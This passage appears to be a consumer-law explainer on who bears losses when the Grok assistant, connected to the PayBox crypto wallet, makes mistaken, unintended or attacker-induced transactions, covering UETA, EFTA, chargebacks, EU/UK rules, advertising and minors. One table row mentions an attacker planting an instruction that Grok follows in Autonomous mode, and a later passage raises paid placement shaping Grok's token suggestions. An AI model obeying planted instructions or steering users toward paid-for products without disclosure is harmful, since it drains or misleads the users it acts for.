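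The user can claim against the token's creator if the creator copied the name to deceive buyers, but creators are often anonymous. A claim against Launchpad is weak because PayBox did what the user approved. SpaceXSI made the mistake possible, but it tells users in its terms to check Grok's answers and makes them responsible for Grok's actions. Even if a claim against SpaceXSI succeeded, someone who uses Grok for free would normally recover at most $100.

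American law allows software to make binding contracts. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), which every state except New York has adopted, two programs can form a contract even if no one reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises such contracts, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the person being bound.

UETA also lets someone who makes an error while dealing with another party's automated system cancel the transaction if the system gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly and return what they received, and they can't have benefited from it. A company can't remove this right in its contract.

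The error rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) was written for someone who types 100 instead of 10 on a shop's website. It probably doesn't help here, because PayBox's approval screen gives the user a chance to catch the error. It is also unclear whether Grok's mistake counts as the user's own, and there may be no identifiable seller to return the token to. MoonPay's US terms follow New York law and PayBox's terms follow the law of the British Virgin Islands, so the companies could argue that UETA doesn't apply.

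Courts have also been reluctant to cancel automated trades just because the result was absurd. In *Quoine v B2C2*, a trading program in Singapore sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market price after a fault at the exchange. The exchange reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's highest court ruled that it had no right to. To decide whether the seller knew of the other side's mistake, the court looked at what the programmer had known when writing the program, since a program has no knowledge of its own. That reasoning is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody writes its trading decisions in advance.

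### Case 2: An Autonomous trade is within the limits but isn't what the user meant

A user holds 5 SOL worth $500 and tells Grok to "keep about $500 in SOL", meaning that Grok should sell some if the value rises. SOL falls from $100 to $70, and Grok buys another $150 of it to get back to $500. The purchase is within the user's $200 limit. SOL then falls another 20%, so the extra purchase loses $30.

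**Who can reverse it?** Again, nobody. The user can sell the extra SOL at the current price, but that fixes the loss.

The user probably has no one to claim against. Under the PayBox terms, a request made with valid credentials and within the permissions the user granted counts as authorised, "whether or not you reviewed it". SpaceXSI could respond to a claim by arguing that Grok's interpretation was reasonable.

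The user would have a much better claim if PayBox had signed a $5,000 purchase despite a $200 limit, without the user's approval. Launchpad would then have broken its promise in the terms to allow only transactions that fit the grant or that the user approves. Launchpad would still rely on its exclusion of liability, and the user would need evidence of the limit at the time, so a screenshot of the settings is worth keeping.

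The law is unsettled on who bears the loss when Grok goes beyond a user's instructions. There are legal rules for human agents who do this, but an AI isn't a legal person, so it can't be sued or owe duties of its own. A court could treat Grok as a tool, which would make its trades the user's own. It could also consider what the user had agreed to let Grok do.

The closest US consumer law is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), which covers bank accounts, debit cards and many payment apps. It defines an unauthorised transfer as one that:

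- someone other than the consumer started
- that person had no actual authority to start
- gave the consumer no benefit

An exception applies to people the consumer has given a card, code or other means of access. If someone lends a friend their debit card to withdraw $20 and the friend takes $200, the bank doesn't have to refund the difference. The consumer stays responsible until they tell the bank that the friend no longer has permission.

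A company could argue that connecting Grok is like lending it the card. The user could answer that the exception applies to a "person", which the rules define as a human being or an organisation, and Grok is neither. But if Grok is only a tool, the company can say that the user started the transfer. Either way, this user has a weak case, because they received the SOL they paid for.

A Grok Bot user in the same situation would have an even harder time. Grok Bot's terms require "appropriate human review" before financial transactions and describe approval controls only as aids. They also refer to customers' internal business purposes, while PayBox's terms ban use on behalf of a business, so someone using the two together at work could follow Grok Bot's terms and still break PayBox's.

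### Case 3: An attacker gets a transaction approved

**Who can reverse a transfer?** No one can, but token issuers and exchanges may be able to stop a thief from spending the money. The companies that issue USDC and PYUSD can freeze tokens at a particular address, and a crypto exchange can freeze a thief's account if the money arrives there. Issuers generally act on orders from courts or law enforcement, which can take days. A thief can swap the stablecoins within minutes for SOL, which has no issuer that could freeze it.

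A victim should use PayBox's kill switch and, if the thief might have the private key, move any remaining funds. They should also send the transaction number to the police, the stablecoin's issuer and any exchange that received the money.

A user whose crypto is stolen can claim against the thief, if anyone can identify them. Launchpad's terms exclude liability for losses from phishing and malware. SpaceXSI's exclude liability for losses from hacking unless the company was grossly negligent or acted deliberately. The user would have a stronger argument if a security flaw in PayBox let the thief in, but would still have to overcome Launchpad's exclusion for negligence.

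Bank customers have much better protection. Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA), someone who reports a lost card or stolen code within two business days of discovering it loses at most $50. If they report it later, the limit is usually $500, but there may be no limit for thefts that occur more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the first one. The bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, and it can't remove these rights by contract.

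If the same law covered PayBox, the result would depend on how the attack worked:

| What the attacker did | Would it count as unauthorised? |
|---|---|
| Broke into the user's account and made the transfer | Yes |
| Tricked the user into revealing a login code, then made the transfer | Yes, according to federal guidance for banks |
| Tricked the user into approving the transfer | Probably not, because the user made it |
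| Planted an instruction that Grok followed in Autonomous mode | Unclear |

In the last case, the attacker had no permission and the user got nothing, so the loss looks like theft. But the transfer used access the user had given Grok. No published court decision seems to have addressed how EFTA applies to prompt injection.

### Does the law on unauthorised transfers cover a wallet?

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act (EFTA) protects electronic transfers of "funds" from a consumer's "account", but Congress passed it in 1978 and didn't say whether either word could include crypto.

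In January 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces the law, proposed to interpret "funds" as including stablecoins and other tokens that people use as money. Under the proposal, some crypto wallets would have counted as accounts. The bureau withdrew it in May 2025, after a change of administration. The withdrawal didn't change the law, so victims can still make the same argument in court.

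A federal judge in New York gave them some support in *Rider v. Uphold* (2023), deciding that crypto can count as funds. But in *Yuille v. Uphold* that same year, another federal judge in New York rejected a customer's EFTA claim because the customer had used the account as an investment, and the law covers only accounts mainly for personal or household purposes. Someone who uses PayBox to pay for meals and flights would therefore have a better argument than someone who trades memecoins.

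Both cases involved a company that held its customers' crypto. A PayBox user would also have to show that Launchpad is a financial institution under the law. Launchpad would answer that it only provides software for a self-custodial wallet. The user could point out that PayBox issues the means of access and agrees to carry out transfers, which is part of the federal rules' definition of a financial institution.

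American customers can keep dollars in a MoonPay balance, and MoonPay promises to investigate errors in that balance if customers report them within 60 days. It normally has to finish within 10 business days. It can take up to 45 days if it credits the disputed amount in the meantime. A customer who uses $100 from the balance to buy PYUSD and sends it to PayBox gives up this protection for the tokens, even though they are still worth $100.

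### Case 4: A card-funded purchase is never delivered

MoonPay can refund a crypto purchase, and the card provider can reverse the charge, which is called a chargeback. It reverses only the card payment, so it works even though the blockchain transfer is final.

When MoonPay sells crypto for ordinary money, it accepts that it is the seller, or "merchant of record", so the user can claim against it. Before doing so, it helps to look up the wallet address on a blockchain explorer, since tokens can arrive without showing in the app. If they haven't arrived, the user can contact MoonPay, which can hold an order for up to seven business days, and then the card provider if MoonPay doesn't resolve the problem.

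The rules depend on how the user paid:

- **US credit card.** Federal law treats goods that never arrived as a billing error. The customer has to write to the card provider within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. The provider must settle the dispute within two billing cycles, and no more than 90 days.
- **US debit card.** EFTA covers thefts and bank errors but not a seller's failure to deliver. Visa's and Mastercard's own rules usually allow a dispute anyway, often for about 120 days.
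- **Bank transfer.** There is normally no chargeback for non-delivery, so the user depends on MoonPay.

On a first $100 purchase, the right to dispute the charge is probably worth the extra 51 cents that a card costs.

A chargeback can also be worth more than a claim against MoonPay. Suppose someone pays $500 for 5 SOL that never arrive. While they argue with MoonPay, SOL drops from $100 to $60 and then recovers. MoonPay's US terms value a claim at the token's lowest price between the loss and the award, so this claim would be worth $300, while a successful chargeback would return the full $500.

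The main unsettled question is what counts as delivery. If MoonPay sends the tokens to the address in the order, the blockchain record proves that it delivered them. A user who loses them in a bad swap a minute later can't honestly claim that they never arrived. It's less clear who bears the loss if Grok or PayBox supplied the wrong address. MoonPay's terms make the customer responsible for the address, but a customer who never saw or typed it could argue that MoonPay's own group made the mistake.

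A false claim can cost the customer money, because Launchpad reserves the right to recover its losses from a chargeback, including fees and the value of the crypto. In the US, if a customer reverses a bank payment, MoonPay can take the money from another linked payment method.

None of this protects someone who pays for a service with crypto. If Grok books a flight through x402 with USDC and the ticket never arrives, there is no card payment to reverse, so the user has to ask the seller for a refund.

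### How the EU and the UK differ

European payment law is clearer about theft from a bank account. The bank has to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day unless it suspects the customer of fraud. The customer can lose up to €50, or £35 in the UK, if a thief used a lost or stolen card or login, and more if the customer was grossly negligent. Under EU law, a record that someone's login was used isn't necessarily enough to prove that they authorised the payment, whereas PayBox's terms take nearly the opposite approach.

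Whether payment law applies again depends on whether the crypto counts as money. SOL doesn't, but EU law treats USDC as electronic money because it is an "e-money token", so some transfers of it fall under payment law. In June 2025, the European Banking Authority advised national regulators to require a payment licence from companies that transfer such tokens for customers, starting in March 2026. This may not cover self-custodial wallets, because the user makes the transfer.

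If a regulator decided that PayBox was a custodian, MiCA would make PayBox liable for crypto lost through incidents that were its fault, up to the crypto's market value when the loss occurred.

UK banks must also refund many customers who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. The rule covers payments in pounds between UK accounts, but not crypto transfers. If someone buys USDC from MoonPay and then sends it to a scammer, the bank can say that the pounds went to a real company that delivered what it sold.

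A UK credit card gives extra protection on purchases of more than £100 and up to £30,000, because the card company shares the seller's liability for breaking the contract. But many UK card companies don't allow crypto purchases, and a $100 order would be too small to qualify.

European consumers may be able to avoid the arbitration clause. In 2023, the High Court in London refused to enforce an American arbitration award that the crypto exchange Kraken had won against a British customer, partly because the arbitrator hadn't applied UK consumer protections. A court might treat Launchpad's clause the same way. A customer who won a judgment would still have to collect from a company in the British Virgin Islands.

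### What consumer groups and the industry want

Consumer groups mostly want the companies that build payment systems to carry more of the loss. The National Consumer Law Center, a US nonprofit, supported the CFPB's proposal on crypto and has long argued that banks should refund people whom scammers trick into paying. It reasons that a company can spread losses over millions of customers and has the data to spot fraud, while a victim may lose their savings.

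Crypto companies answered that a wallet developer can't refund a payment it never held or reverse one on a blockchain. This is a good argument when applied to simple wallet software, but a weaker one for PayBox, which checks every request and can refuse to sign. Launchpad couldn't get the money back, but it could pay compensation, as a bank does when it can't recover stolen money.

Loyal Agents, a project of Stanford University and the nonprofit Consumer Reports, works on AI agents that put their users' interests first. It compared the terms of several AI services and found that Grok's April 2026 terms left risk with the user through a liability cap and use-at-your-own-risk clauses. ChatGPT's and Gemini's consumer terms did much the same, so switching assistants wouldn't solve the problem.

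In January 2026, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority started a review of how AI could change consumer finance, including agents that act for customers. In March, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority told businesses that they are responsible for what their AI agents do, as they are for their staff. That guidance helps someone misled by a shop's chatbot, but it doesn't settle who pays when the customer's own agent makes a mistake.

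The payments industry has responded mainly with better records of what the customer allowed. Visa and Mastercard both announced systems for AI agents in April 2025. Visa's replaces the card number with a limited payment token, and Mastercard's lets verified agents buy within rules the customer sets, as Grigera Naón reports. In September 2025, Google proposed a standard in which the customer signs a "mandate" describing what the agent may buy. If a customer allowed shoes for up to $80 and the agent bought a $300 coat, the mandate would help prove that the agent had exceeded its permission.

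Such records make it easier to establish who was at fault, but they don't determine who pays. They could even hurt a customer who signed a vague mandate, just as a broad PayBox grant hurts the customer who gave it.

### Advertising crypto on a social network

MoonPay's announcement of the Grok connection describes how easy it is to "move, trade, and spend money". Its main text doesn't list any fees or mention that crypto can lose its value. The warnings are in the terms of use, where users must declare that they are "financially and technically sophisticated enough" to understand the risks, even though they use the product by typing ordinary sentences.

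US law bans misleading advertising and requires people who are paid to promote a product to disclose the payment clearly. The rules are stricter for crypto that counts as a security. In 2022, Kim Kardashian paid $1.26 million to settle SEC charges that she had promoted a token on Instagram without revealing her $250,000 fee. In the EU, MiCA requires authorised crypto companies to give fair and clear information and to warn clients about risks. Launchpad, which calls its services unregulated, may not accept that these duties apply to PayBox.

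Grok makes disclosure harder because someone might correctly label a paid recommendation on X, but Grok could repeat the praise without the label. Elon Musk also said in August 2025 that advertisers would be able to pay to appear in Grok's suggestions. If Grok recommended a token because its creator had paid, the user would need to know before reaching PayBox's approval screen, which isn't designed to show who influenced the choice.

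There is no public evidence that X or SpaceXSI earns a commission on PayBox trades. MoonPay promises in its US terms to show all fees before the customer accepts an order, so a Grok user who sees an ecosystem fee can ask MoonPay who receives it.

### Teenagers

Grok accepts users from the age of 13 with a parent's permission, while PayBox and Grok Bot require users to be 18. A 15-year-old with permission can therefore use Grok and read about PayBox there, but can't legally sign up for it.

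PayBox's terms ask users to confirm that they are 18, but MoonPay hasn't said whether PayBox checks. The identity check for buying crypto should stop most teenagers, but a friend could send them tokens instead.

In most US states, a minor can cancel a contract, so a court might refuse to apply Launchpad's terms to a 15-year-old. But that wouldn't bring back tokens the teenager had already sent to someone else. Grok's terms make parents responsible for everything their child does with Grok. Parents can reduce the risk by checking which connectors are on the child's Grok account and keeping saved payment cards off it.
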